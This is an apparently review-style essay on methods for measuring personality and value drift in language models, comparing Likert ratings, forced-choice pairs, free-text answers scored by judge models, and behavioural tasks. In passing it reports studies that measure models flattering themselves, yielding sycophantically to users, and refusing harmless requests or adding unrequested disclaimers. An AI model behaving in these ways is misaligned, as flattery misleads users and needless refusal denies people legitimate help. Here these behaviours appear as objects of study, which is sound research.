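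In Schulte and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 respondents, 30 traits, realistic loadings and only forward-keyed statements, the typical error in an individual score was still at least 0.46 standard deviations. If the errors at two turns were independent, a persona would have to change by about 1.3 standard deviations before the change clearly exceeded the error. Some errors would be the same at both turns and cancel out. Researchers can reduce others by repeating the questionnaire on copies of the transcript.

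The simpler alternative is to stop estimating separate trait levels. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) compares language models on forced-choice scenarios using only descriptive analysis of ranks, without fitting an item response model. A researcher studying drift could similarly count how many of a model's pairwise preferences had reversed by turn 40. This would show that the model's answers had changed, but not how much each trait had risen or fallen.

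### Changes that matched pairs can miss

The worked example needed a pair with one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed statement. If high levels of both traits are desirable, such a pair contains a flattering statement and an unflattering one, such as "Respect others" and "Shirk my duties". A respondent who wants to look good will choose the flattering one. Schulte and colleagues describe this as a dilemma. Pairs keyed in the same direction resist faking but mainly show how traits compare with each other. Mixed pairs also show the traits' absolute levels, but they are easy to fake.

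Okada and colleagues required 40–60% of their pairs to be mixed, meaning that the two statements are keyed in opposite directions, and 12 of the final 30 are. But all 12 involve neuroticism, the only one of the five traits for which a low level is desirable. If we replace neuroticism with its opposite, calmness, all 30 pairs join statements keyed in the same direction. Schulte and colleagues warn that reversing a trait in this way only moves the problem elsewhere.

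The shifts were much smaller with matched pairs, perhaps because the models described the personas honestly despite the instruction to make a good impression, or perhaps because the format hid the effect. Trying to make a good impression raises agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, openness and calmness together, and matched pairs can barely register a joint rise. Either explanation would help keep desirability out of the scores. But the scores might also hardly change if a persona really became kinder, calmer and more diligent during a conversation.

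The fairly good recovery of the assigned profiles doesn't rule this out. An error-free score that showed only how each trait compared with the persona's own average would still correlate at about 0.74 with the assigned trait, given the trait correlations that Okada and colleagues report using to generate the personas.

Averaging the shifts over personas can also hide a loss of differences between the profiles. The assigned traits should average roughly zero over the 50 personas. If a model told to make a good impression had answered "about the same" to every pair, the average shift could therefore have been close to zero even though all the profiles had become nearly identical. Okada and colleagues compare the shifts with recovery results from the honest condition, which don't show whether the profiles could still be recovered when the model was told to make a good impression.

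Drift is easier to interpret when researchers use both ratings and matched pairs. If all five trait ratings move in the desirable direction while the choices in the pairs stay the same, the change may be real or the model may be flattering itself. If the ratings move and the model also starts to prefer agreeable statements to equally desirable conscientious ones, a general tendency to flatter itself is a less likely explanation.

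### Rankings of three statements

In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) used groups of three statements from a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO and a simpler scoring method. Six models ranked the statements in each group from most to least similar to themselves. A forward-keyed statement earned 1 point for first place, 0 for second and −1 for third, and reverse-keyed statements earned the opposite. Each model saw every group in all six possible orders. The table shows consistency scores for four of the models, where the maximum score is 1.

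| Model | Forced choice | Ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The table can't show which format measures personality better, because its two columns measure different things. The consistency figure for forced choice, which is higher for three of these models, is based on how often the same statement beats another across the six orders. It can't fall below 0.5, and random rankings would give about 0.66. The ratings figure depends on the gap between forward-keyed and recoded reverse-keyed items. GPT-4o's 0.73 corresponds to an average gap of 1.9 points on a seven-point scale, which would be a response bias of about 0.9 in the measurement equation. The low ratings figures are therefore further evidence of response bias.

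Li and colleagues also conclude that forced choice is less affected by temperature than ratings are. In their experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 gave stable scores at temperatures from 0 to 1, while GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and GLM-4-9B varied noticeably above 0.7. However, they varied the temperature only for forced choice, so they can't show that ratings would have changed more.

The claim that forced choice separates models better has mixed support. Forced choice produced clearer differences between traits within a model, such as conscientiousness well above agreeableness, where the ratings were almost equal. But GPT-3.5 stood out from the other models less on forced choice than on ratings. The format itself also creates some of the difference between traits, because the model has to put one of three statements last even if all three describe it equally well.

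### Position, refusals and imperfect matching

Forced choice does not remove position bias. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 picked the option in the same position up to 91.67% of the time, and only averaging over 32 versions of the prompt solved the problem. Okada and colleagues randomised which statement appeared on the left, so that a preference for one side adds noise instead of systematic bias. With only 30 pairs, that noise may not average out, so researchers measuring drift should present each pair in both orders.

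Some models avoid choosing. When a model ranked all three statements equally, Li and colleagues repeated the request until it gave a valid ranking. They acknowledge that statements such as "insult people" can trigger a model's safety training and that repeated prompting may make the answers less authentic. Measuring low levels of a trait often requires undesirable statements. In 12 of Okada and colleagues' 30 pairs, both statements have a desirability below 3.5.

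The "about the same" option reduces the need to repeat requests, but if a model picks it more often as a conversation goes on, the estimated traits will move closer together, as they would if an assigned persona were fading. Researchers should therefore report, for each turn, how often the model gives this answer and how many requests they had to repeat.

The studies also vary in how closely they matched statements on desirability. Li and colleagues allowed differences of up to two points on a ten-point scale, so a model could still often pick the most flattering statement. Okada and colleagues matched their pairs much more closely, but many statements had ratings near the maximum of 9, which may hide differences between them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the desirability ratings and were also among the nine models tested, so the pairs may be better matched for these two than for the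 rest.

Statements matched on desirability may also stop being matched during a conversation. "Treat all people equally" and "Complete tasks successfully" both have a desirability of 9.00 for adults in general. After forty turns with a user who praises efficiency, a model that adapts to its audience may find the second statement more desirable. Its conscientiousness would then seem to rise and its agreeableness to fall. To check for this, the researcher could ask for new desirability ratings at turn 40 in a copy of the transcript.

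### Instructed faking and ordinary desirability

Okada and colleagues measured how far scores moved when they told models to make a good impression rather than answer honestly. This difference doesn't capture any desirability bias already present under the honest instruction. A model that gives flattering answers under both instructions would show almost no shift, even if its ratings were badly distorted.

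The models in the batch experiment by Salecha and colleagues received no instruction to look good, so the shift in their scores is closer to what might happen in an ordinary conversation. They were also answering as themselves, while the models in the matched-pairs study were playing assigned personas. An explicit instruction may make a model abandon its persona when recognising a test would not. A more direct test of forced choice would present matched pairs in batches of 1 and 20, without an instruction to impress, and check whether the scores still changed with batch size.

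## Comparisons of ratings with free-text answers

With Likert ratings and forced choices, a model responds to statements someone else wrote. Users mostly read the model's own writing, so a researcher who finds drift in the ratings will want to know whether the writing has changed too.

Free text can mean a self-description, an interview answer or an ordinary reply. For a self-description, the researcher asks the model what it is like, and it might write that it is patient and likes to help. In an interview, the model answers a questionnaire item reworded as an open question, such as the earlier one about helping someone even if its own work suffers. An ordinary reply responds to a user's request, such as for advice about a friend who keeps eating their food, and any values it expresses are incidental to that request.

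A model that wrongly rates itself as patient can also wrongly describe itself as patient in free text. An ordinary reply to a user avoids this error because it makes no claim about the model. But it's harder to score, since the user's problem partly determines which values come up.

### Errors in scoring free text

To turn text into a number, researchers usually give it to a judge model or to a classifier trained to detect values. A judge prompt in *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025), for example, asks how well an item describes a character, given the character's answer, from 1 ("very much so") to 7 ("not at all"). The result depends on the scorer as well as the text:

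score = trait expressed in the text + scorer's bias + noise

A scorer's bias, like a response bias, cancels out when turns are compared if it is constant, but it may not if it depends on the length or style of the answer. For example, if a judge rates longer replies as more helpful and the model's replies get shorter, the model will seem to become less helpful.

Language models used as judges can score free-text answers much as people do. In *LMLPA*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) rewrote the BFI-44 as open questions and had three people with psychology training score GPT-4 Turbo's 44 answers. GPT-4 Turbo also scored the answers, and its scores correlated with the three people's at 0.83 to 0.88, while the people's scores correlated with each other at over 0.8. However, the answers covered all five traits, so a judge could agree with people by giving low scores for neuroticism and high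 scores for everything else. These correlations don't show that a judge would notice a slightly less agreeable answer at turn 40 of a conversation.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether open questions reduce order effects. Reversing the judge's scale changed 6 of its 44 scores, while reversing the scale on the ordinary BFI-44 changed 16 of the 44 ratings GPT-4 Turbo gave itself. But the answering model saw the reversed scale only in the second test. The open-question prompt also contained a kind of scale, because it told the model to use "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never" in each answer. Reversing that list changed the chosen word in 8 answers. A fairer comparison would reverse both the list and the judge's scale.

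One of those eight changes shows why the scorer has to read the whole answer. When asked how much disrespectful text it generates, GPT-4 Turbo wrote in one version that it never does, and in the other that it always strives to be respectful. A scorer that looked only for the frequency word would have recorded a change from "never" to "always", the largest possible.

The judge in this system scores the trait directly, for example from 1 ("Very Conservative") to 5 ("Very Open"), even when the question comes from a reverse-keyed item. If the judge tends to pick high numbers, it will therefore raise the scores for both regular and reverse-keyed items, and comparing them won't reveal the bias. The comparison can still expose an answering model that says "often" to every question. To detect the judge's bias, researchers have to reverse its scale.

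Scorers can disagree much more about values. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) applied five scoring methods to the same free-text answers from openly available models. ValueLlama checks whether an answer supports or opposes a value, DeBERTa only detects whether a value is present, and FULCRA estimates a whole value profile.

| Scoring method | Answers with any value found | Answers with several values | Same top value as DeBERTa by sentence |
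| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ValueLlama | 53.1% | 26.4% | 31.3% |
| DeBERTa on extracted value statements | 96.3% | 0.3% | 58.8% |
| DeBERTa by sentence | 97.1% | 1.1% | |
| DeBERTa on the whole text | 97.1% | 12.6% | 82.2% |
| FULCRA | 97.1% | 95.7% | 32.1% |

Running DeBERTa on the whole text instead of single sentences changed the top value in 18% of answers. The scores of FULCRA's top two values typically differed by only 0.00024, so a trivial change in wording could reverse their order.

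People also found the task difficult. Three annotators labelled 200 of the answers and agreed only moderately about which values were present, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). FULCRA matched the majority labels best, but on only 91 answers. If researchers studying drift find that a model's writing has shifted from security to benevolence, they should check the result with a second scorer.

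### Interviews with role-playing models

Interviews became a common alternative to self-ratings after Xintao Wang and others introduced InCharacter, a test of role-playing models, in 2023. As Peng and Chen (2026) describe the method in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, the researcher rewrites questionnaire items as open questions, the model answers in character, and another model assigns the scores. According to *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs* (2024), the InCharacter team found that self-ratings could conflict with the models' actual personalities. However, the team compared the scores with an outside description of each character, so a better result meant a closer match to the character. A model that played a character badly could therefore get a poor result even if its self-ratings accurately described its performance.

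Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-Driven Hierarchical Role-Playing Agents*, switched to interviews because the options their agents chose on a Likert scale often didn't fit the explanations that came with them. They had ChatGPT question the agent about each item over three rounds, then choose the best-fitting option five times and settle on a consistent answer. Repeating the judgement can't correct a misleading question or a bias that affects all five judgements.

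Interviews don't always have a practical advantage. Peng and Chen obtained characters' personality types from self-ratings, interviews and votes on a fan website, then added them to role-playing prompts. On one Chinese benchmark, GPT-4o's score for staying in character rose from 2.80 out of 5 to 2.98 with self-rated types, 2.96 with interview types and 2.88 with the fans' types. The three methods may still have produced different types, but the result suggests that self-ratings can be good enough for writing a prompt, even if they are too imprecise to measure drift.

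Rewording an item can also change what it measures. Zheng and colleagues turned "does things efficiently" into a question about how far the model uses its training dataset to answer efficiently. A model playing a detective would have to drop the role to answer this. They also turned "is depressed, blue" into a question about how often the model generates text expressing sadness, hopelessness or low energy. The free-text answer is still a self-report, because the model estimates how often it writes sad text instead of writing any.

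### Ratings and replies to real queries

Ordinary replies provide a stronger test because the model isn't answering questions about itself. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one that tested GPT-NeoX-20B) compared questionnaire ratings with such replies in eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. The models completed two versions of the PVQ and two of the BFI, each with the scale in both directions.

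The replies came from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five plausible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking and had also completed the PVQ-21 and BFI-10. A reply received a tag for a value or personality trait if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with people's scores on that value or trait.

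The models didn't write anything in the main test. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to produce each of the five replies, then scored each value or trait as follows:

score = average over queries of the average log P(reply | query) for replies with that tag

The table shows how closely the rankings of values or traits agreed, averaged over the eight models. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means no relationship.

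| | Long and short questionnaire | Long questionnaire and replies | Short questionnaire and replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten values (PVQ-40, PVQ-21) | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Big Five (BFI-44, BFI-10) | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The difference between the first column and the other two is large, but the first column is a high standard because it compares long and short versions of the same questionnaire, answered in the same format. The results for individual models are also very noisy, especially for personality. With five traits, even unrelated rankings typically have correlations about 0.5 above or below zero. The correlations between the BFI-44 and the replies, 0.90 for the largest Qwen3 model and −0.50 for the larger Gemma model, are therefore weak evidence about those two models.

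A value could also rank low simply because its replies are long. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability usually falls with each extra token. At an average of −1 per token, a 60-token reply scores −60 and a 90-token reply scores −90. When Song and colleagues used the average log-probability per token instead, the questionnaires still agreed significantly better with each other than with the replies.

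Length is less of a problem for drift research because the researcher can score the same replies at different turns. Suppose a kind reply has a log-probability of −62 at turn 5 and −66 at turn 40, while a selfish reply to the same query falls from −70 to −71. Both have become less likely, perhaps because the conversation has changed the model's style. But the kind reply's advantage has shrunk from 8 to 5, which would be a sign of drift if it happened across many queries.

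This method still doesn't measure unconstrained writing. Song and colleagues had each model write ten replies to every query, then ranked these and the five prepared replies together by probability. The most likely prepared reply typically came fourth out of 15, so at least one prepared reply was usually plausible. But by turn 40 of a conversation, a model might express a value in a way that none of the five covers. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities.

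Song and colleagues also found that people's questionnaire scores predicted their reactions to the replies, even for participants whose data hadn't been used to assign the tags. However, the participants rated the replies, while the models assigned probabilities to them. The check shows that the replies are related to the questionnaires, but not how well people's ratings would match what they would write to someone asking for advice.

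### Recognisable and disguised items

A model may rate similar items consistently because it recognises what they measure. Song and colleagues gave seven of the models the definition of a value or trait and asked whether a questionnaire item or a reply measured it. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of "yes" answers that were correct with the share of true matches found and have a maximum of 1. The average was between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires but 0.09 for the replies.

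The replies' tags depend on who identified with them, and a reply may appeal to people who value tradition without mentioning tradition. The very low score for the replies therefore doesn't necessarily mean that their values are well hidden. Chetvergov and colleagues compared the human correlations behind the tags with value scores from their five text-scoring methods, and the typical correlation was close to zero for every method. A model's preference for replies tagged as benevolent may therefore differ from how benevolent its writing looks to a judge.

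Recognition could explain why ratings seem so coherent. In the PVQ-40, the value that an item measured explained 53% of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with 23% expected by chance. For the BFI-44, the figures were 49% and 9%. The replies' value tags explained no more of the variation in their log-probabilities than expected by chance. However, the tags explained only 8% of the variation in people's average ratings of the replies, compared with 2% expected by chance, so there was little structure for the models to reproduce.

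As a more direct test, Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items from the PVQ-40 and BFI-44 to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the BFI-44, the share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, and it fell in all eight models. On the PVQ-40, it fell from 53% to 43%, but it fell in only five models and the change was not statistically significant. Agreement between questionnaires and replies also increased slightly for values and traits.

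These results support the recognition explanation, at least for personality, but the rewriting also made the items more specific. A talkative person can still stop talking when everyone else has run out of things to say. Answers to narrower items would agree less with each other even if the model couldn't recognise any of the items. Giving both versions to people would help to separate the two effects, because a similar drop in people would suggest that the items caused it.

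The researchers also compared four models before and after instruction tuning. On the original PVQ-40, tuning increased the share of variation explained from 42% to 61% on average, while on the disguised version it stayed at 45%. With only four pairs of models, this evidence is suggestive at best. If the result holds up, instruction tuning makes models more consistent on value items they recognise, which could explain some of the stability in repeated ratings.

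### Personas in ratings and replies

If a persona prompt changes the ratings, it should also change the replies. Song and colleagues gave seven models eight demographic personas and measured how each persona shifted the ranking scores for the ten values. They compared these shifts with differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. The table shows the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 if they have the same direction and −1 if they have opposite directions.

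| Persona | PVQ-40 ratings | Replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Below university education | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.60 | −0.03 |

The ratings mostly shifted in the same direction as people's, but by more. Relative to the spread of the ten values in the original profile, the average shift on the PVQ-40 was 0.67, compared with 0.20 in people. The free-text answers shifted by 0.37, so the personas did affect them, though apparently not in a human-like way.

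The pairs of opposite values in the last column suggest an explanation. If men differ from the overall average in one direction, women must differ in the other, so a model whose replies shifted in the same way for both personas would get two similarities of about the same size but with opposite signs. That is roughly what happened for gender, politics and education. Adding a persona may have changed the replies in the same way whichever group the prompt named, for example by making them more personal.

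A drift study can have the same problem if a conversation about politics changes a model's replies only because it is long. This is another reason to use an equally long conversation on a different topic as a baseline. Researchers should also be careful with the human benchmark, because the survey measured how groups rate values, not how they would reply to the queries.

Rozen and colleagues found that models' ratings within a single session can closely reproduce the structure of human values. With just the PVQ-RR instructions, the models gave almost the same answers every time or rated items for the same value inconsistently. Their ratings were much more human-like when the prompt told them to answer as a person with a particular value, such as "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution". They then rated neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle high and opposite ones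 low.

Rozen and colleagues calculated the correlations between values across 300 completed questionnaires and drew a map that places strongly correlated values close together. They then measured its distance from the human map, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The distance ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 with the basic instructions and from 0.10 to 0.23 when the prompt included a value.

Rozen and colleagues studied only ratings, so this doesn't contradict the results for replies, but it does weaken a useful check for drift. A rise in power and a fall in universalism during a conversation would fit Schwartz's theory, and so look more like a real shift in values than a response bias. That inference is weaker because one phrase in the prompt is enough to make ratings follow Schwartz's circle of values. A user who talks about protecting nature at turn 30 could have the same effect on PVQ ratings without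 changing the model's advice.

### The same situations in three formats

The PVQ and replies to users differ in content as well as format, which makes comparing them a problem. Chetvergov and colleagues kept the content constant, using 5,144 situations with two or five possible responses each. The models rated each response separately, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote an answer without seeing the options.

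In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but consistently chose a different response when it had to choose. Its free-text answer discussed legal options, safety and regaining control.

For the 17 model configurations with enough data, the median rank correlation between value profiles was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free text, and 0.43 for ratings and free text. The correlation between the PVQ-40 and free text was only 0.04, based on 14 configurations. Most of the disagreement between a questionnaire and free text may therefore come from the difference in content. However, the same scorer assigned values to the prepared responses and to the free text. This could have raised the first three correlations but not the fourth, because the PVQ-40 has its own scoring key.

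Chetvergov and colleagues don't conclude that ratings and free text share a profile, because their main scorer detected no value in too many of the free-text answers. In the ten configurations with their clearest positive results, which concern only ratings and choices, the models reliably chose responses that they had rated higher.

They also showed models their own free-text answers next to the prepared responses. All 17 configurations that met the criteria for this test preferred their own answers, even when the scorer found a different value profile in them. Researchers could adapt this test to measure drift by asking a model at turn 40 to choose between its own reply from turn 5 and several alternatives. This wouldn't require scoring the text for values, but the model might choose its own reply because it prefers the style.

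### Short answers and long arguments

Different lengths of free text can also produce different value profiles. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave five families of small models 1,360 everyday dilemmas. For the short answers, the models chose one of two actions, each linked to a set of values. A ranking algorithm designed for team games then estimated the strength of each value from these choices, treating the two sets of values as opposing teams.

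For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the values they preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument from a list of 301. The earlier a value appeared, the higher its score. The short-answer and long-answer profiles correlated weakly, though somewhat more strongly in models trained as assistants. The profiles from 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than with the one from 5.

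Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring, which works quite differently for choices and long answers. A value's long-answer score is its average position in the answers that mention it, so a value that appears in only one answer, but comes first there, scores higher than one that appears in every answer, usually second. Random variation also limits the agreement. One of the models, OLMo 7B, gave inconsistent profiles even when it answered the same dilemmas repeatedly with ten arguments each.

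Answer length also affects measurements of drift. If a model gives five reasons at turn 5 and two at turn 40, the values expressed in its writing may differ only because the second answer is shorter. Researchers can prevent this by asking for the same number of reasons at both turns, but the answers are then less like ordinary replies. Alternatively, they can leave the length free and compare each reply with others of similar length from the start of the conversation.

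### Studies that find agreement

By contrast, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) tested models on 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics and found them relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. Models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia.

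These results can be compatible with the weak correlations between value profiles. A model may choose "support" in a multiple-choice question about euthanasia and also write a supportive essay, but the essay could appeal to personal freedom in one run and to compassion in another. Measuring only the model's position would miss this change in values. Whether the change is relevant to drift depends on whether the researcher cares about the model's conclusions or its reasons.

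Models may also avoid taking a position in free-text answers. Didenko and colleagues cite a spot check in which five of GPT-4's six free-text answers were balanced, although the multiple-choice version required a preference. They also cite research in which models showed stronger cultural leanings without fixed options. So removing the options doesn't always have the same effect, and a change from a clear opinion to a balanced essay may reflect the question's format.

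Zhang and colleagues found much stronger agreement in their user-simulator study. Each persona rated itself, chose what to do in 30 everyday situations and answered 18 open questions about its behaviour. Each option in the situations had a fixed score, and a judge model scored the open answers. Across the 75 fictional characters and public figures, self-ratings correlated with the situation choices at 0.80 and with the judge's scores at 0.71, averaged over six narrow traits. For personas based on chatbot users' conversations, self-ratings correlated with the judge's scores at 0.67 in one dataset and 0.59 in another.

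Here the judge is an observer who reads the persona's answers. The fan votes in the same study are a different kind of observer rating, because the voters know the character from books, films or public life and haven't read the model's text. Self-ratings correlated slightly more strongly with these votes (0.62) than scenario choices (0.57) or judged answers (0.52) did. This advantage depended on the prompt, since the correlation for self-ratings was 0.95 when the prompt stated the character's traits but only about 0.30 when it contained just dialogue or a description based on dialogue.

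The open questions in this study were much closer to the questionnaire than advice to a user would be, because they targeted the same six traits and the same persona description shaped both sets of answers. The agreement is also weaker for absolute scores. Across the 75 personas, the ordinary correlation between self-ratings and judged answers was 0.71, but Lin's concordance coefficient, which penalises differences in level and spread, was 0.59. A judge might place a persona at 3.5 when it rates itself 4.5, so researchers measuring drift can't use a self-rating from turn 5 as the baseline for a judged answer at turn 40.

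The range of personas also helps to explain the high correlations. Two methods are more likely to agree on which of two fictional characters is ruder than on a small change within one character. If the self-ratings varied only a quarter as much, while the free-text scores stayed equally scattered around the values predicted from the ratings, a correlation of 0.71 would fall to about 0.24. A persona that drifts by half a point may therefore show little agreement between its ratings and its writing, even when both methods distinguish characters well.

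## Comparisons of self-ratings with behaviour

The user-simulator study's open questions and everyday situations still relied on each persona's account of what it would do. A stricter test is to have a model make a decision and check whether its self-ratings predicted it. If they don't, researchers can infer little from a change in the ratings at turn 40 about how the model will treat the user at turn 41.

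### What counts as behaviour

Chat models produce only text in these studies, so behaviour here means a model's response to a task other than describing itself. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) adapted four such tasks from human experiments.

| Tendency | Task | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-taking | Choose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carry a penalty | Number of cards |
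| Sycophancy | Judge moral dilemmas, then judge them again after the user suggests the opposite answer | Share of answers changed to match the user |
| Honesty | Answer factual questions with a confidence rating, then rate the same answers again | Match between confidence and accuracy, and between the two ratings |
| Implicit bias | Assign words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two groups, such as Black or White | How far the assignments follow a stereotype, from −1 to 1 |

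These tasks are still artificial. A model loses nothing when it turns over a bad card, and sorting words is very different from treating someone unfairly.

Personality scores predict single acts weakly even in people. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, note that correlations between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed 0.20, which means that the trait accounts for about 4% of the differences in that behaviour. An agreeable person may turn down a request because they are late, tired or short of money. Over many different occasions these other causes partly cancel out, so the trait predicts someone's average behaviour better than any one act. If a trait has a correlation of r with each of n acts, and the acts correlate with each other at ρ, its correlation with their average is:

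r·√(n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ))

If a questionnaire score correlates at 0.20 with a single act, it should correlate at 0.53 with the average of 20 varied acts that correlate with each other at only 0.1. For 20 rounds of the same card game, which might correlate with each other at 0.8, the figure is only 0.22. Each task in the table repeats one kind of decision, so averaging over the rounds probably helps little. A questionnaire could therefore measure a model's traits well and still correlate at only about 0.2 with these tasks.

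### Big Five scores and the four tasks

Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation (self-control and working towards goals). The models ranged from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model completed all the tests 27 times, three times for each combination of three neutral system prompts and three temperatures. The researchers then checked whether trait scores across runs were related to behaviour in the same direction as in people. More extraverted people, for example, tend to take more risks.

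About 24% of the associations between self-rated traits and task behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in humans, compared with 50% expected by chance. This share ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness, and no trait was clearly above chance. Qwen3 235B reached 82% and was the only model whose confidence interval excluded 50%, but one such result among 12 models isn't strong evidence that it differs from the others.

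This doesn't prove that self-ratings fail to predict behaviour. Runs of one model without a persona differ mostly by chance, so there may have been no real personality differences to use for prediction. Kocielnik and colleagues later varied the same kinds of settings and compared Big Five scores from two sessions with identical settings. The correlations were between 0.01 and 0.10, so the differences between settings were almost entirely noise, which can't predict what a model does in a separate conversation.

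The persona experiment is more informative because it changed the self-ratings a lot. Han and colleagues used three styles of prompt to tell models to be agreeable or to have strong self-regulation. They then predicted from each run's scores whether it had used the persona. An increase of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had used the agreeable persona by about 50. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by 1.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Sycophancy was a significant but weak predictor for one of the prompt styles. The self-regulation persona raised self-rated self-regulation but had no significant effect on risk-taking in any style.

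This is good evidence that a prompt can change self-ratings much more than behaviour. However, the comparison was somewhat tilted towards finding a larger change in ratings, because the prompts used trait adjectives close to the wording of the items, while an agreeable character has no obvious reason to change its verdict on a moral dilemma. A task in which the model could give something up to help someone would have been a better match.

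### Traits written for language models

The Big Five may be the wrong traits to measure in language models. Models don't do some of the things that Big Five questionnaires ask about, such as going to parties, but they do differ in how often they refuse harmless requests or add unrequested disclaimers. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about such habits. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 described a situation and offered four possible responses. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

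A factor analysis, which groups items that rise and fall together, sorted 100 of the rated statements into five traits. Each of the 25 models also answered 20 ordinary user requests five times, which produced 2,500 writing samples. Three judge models rated all the samples, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-ratings and people | Self-ratings and judges | People and judges |
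| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (keeps to the request, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (is cautious, refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (is original and opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles, disclaimers and offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

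The guardedness result is the strongest evidence against self-ratings. People and judges agreed well about which models were guarded, so the models differed in a detectable way, but the self-ratings did not reflect those differences. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

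Verbosity is the exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-ratings and human ratings. The human ratings were noisy, with a reliability of 0.31, so even a perfect self-rating could have reached a correlation of only about √0.31 = 0.56. The observed correlation is 71% of that limit. But its confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that it would take about 50 models to confirm a correlation of this size. Self-rated verbosity correlated only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote and 0.26 with the number of disclaimers. Among the measures taken directly from the text, it predicted only how often a model offered further help, and only barely (0.35).

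These correlations compare different models in their default state, so they can't show whether a model's self-rating would rise if the model became more guarded during a conversation.

### When judge models agree with self-ratings

Judge models may be a poor substitute for human raters when checking self-ratings. For responsiveness, self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' scores but at only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who used only judge models would have concluded that the self-ratings were fairly accurate.

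Length and formatting don't explain the difference. When Contreras controlled for response length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation between self-ratings and judges' ratings rose to 0.67. This may be because models share an idea of a good assistant, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. Using several judges wouldn't solve this, because they could all have the same bias. The study already used judges from three developers and never let one rate a model from its own developer.

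The evidence for the warning is limited. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is significant at p = 0.04 without correction for testing several traits, and for verbosity the self-ratings agreed better with people than with judges. The judges scored all 2,500 samples and people scored only 300, so the judges' averages are less noisy. But correcting for noise raises the correlation with people to only 0.26, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

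In a drift study, a judge with this bias could confirm a change that no reader would notice. If a model rates itself as more responsive at turn 40 than at an earlier turn and a judge agrees, the researcher should still have people rate some replies from both turns.

### Questions about a specific act

Kocielnik and colleagues, most of whom also worked on *The Personality Illusion*, offer the strongest reply to these negative results. They argue that the earlier questionnaires covered traits that were too general and were given in a different conversation from the one in which the model acted.

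One study replaced trait items with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour. In this theory, what people do depends largely on their intention to do that specific thing. Intention in turn depends on whether they think it is a good idea (attitude), feel that others expect it (subjective norm) and feel able to do it (perceived control). In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, compared with 0.20 for broad traits.

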